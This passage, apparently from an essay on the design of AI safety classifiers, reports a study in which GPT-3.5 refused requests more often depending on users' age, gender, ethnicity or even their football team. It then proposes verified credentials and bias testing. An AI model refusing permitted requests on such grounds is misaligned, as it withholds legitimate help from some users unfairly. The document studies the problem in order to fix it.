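A classifier that is given information about users can also learn to flag some of them more often for no good reason. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 short invented biographies of users and then made requests that it might refuse. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information from users described as younger, female or Asian American. It was also more likely to refuse to argue for a political position that the user seemed likely to oppose. Even the football team a user supported changed how often the model refused, apparently because it inferred the user's politics from the team.

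The study measured an old assistant's own refusals, not a separate classifier's verdicts, so it doesn't show that today's safety classifiers behave this way. But details unrelated to danger can clearly affect a model's decisions. A biography that includes "cardiologist" often includes a name, an age and a home town too, and a developer can't easily make a model use only the occupation.

Information about the speaker can also sometimes correct a bias, as it did when Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in. A guard model might make fewer mistakes about reclaimed slurs if its input showed that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets. But a company would then have to record or guess its users' race and sexual orientation, and many people would reasonably prefer an occasional wrong block to that.

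#### Verified facts instead of biographies

Much of the privacy and stereotyping problem comes from giving the classifier free text. A developer could instead verify one relevant fact, such as a medical licence, and pass the classifier only a yes or no. The classifier would not need the user's name, age or past conversations, and an attacker could not get looser filters by typing a false claim. Access programmes already work roughly like this, since an approved account gets different safeguards.

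Loosening filters for millions of clinicians and students would require much cheaper checks than those for Red Team Access. Light checks could be enough if they unlocked only low-risk topics, such as clinical toxicology or undergraduate virology, while work on dangerous pathogens still required strict ones. People in countries without searchable professional registers would still be at a disadvantage, so the ordinary classifier would have to remain usable without verification.

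Developers could test such a system for bias before releasing it by running the same harmless requests with different user profiles, changing one detail at a time, and comparing the false-positive rates. Changing the user's profession should affect the rate only where the developer intended it to, and changing the name, age or football team should not affect it at all. No one appears to have published a test of this kind for any deployed safety classifier.
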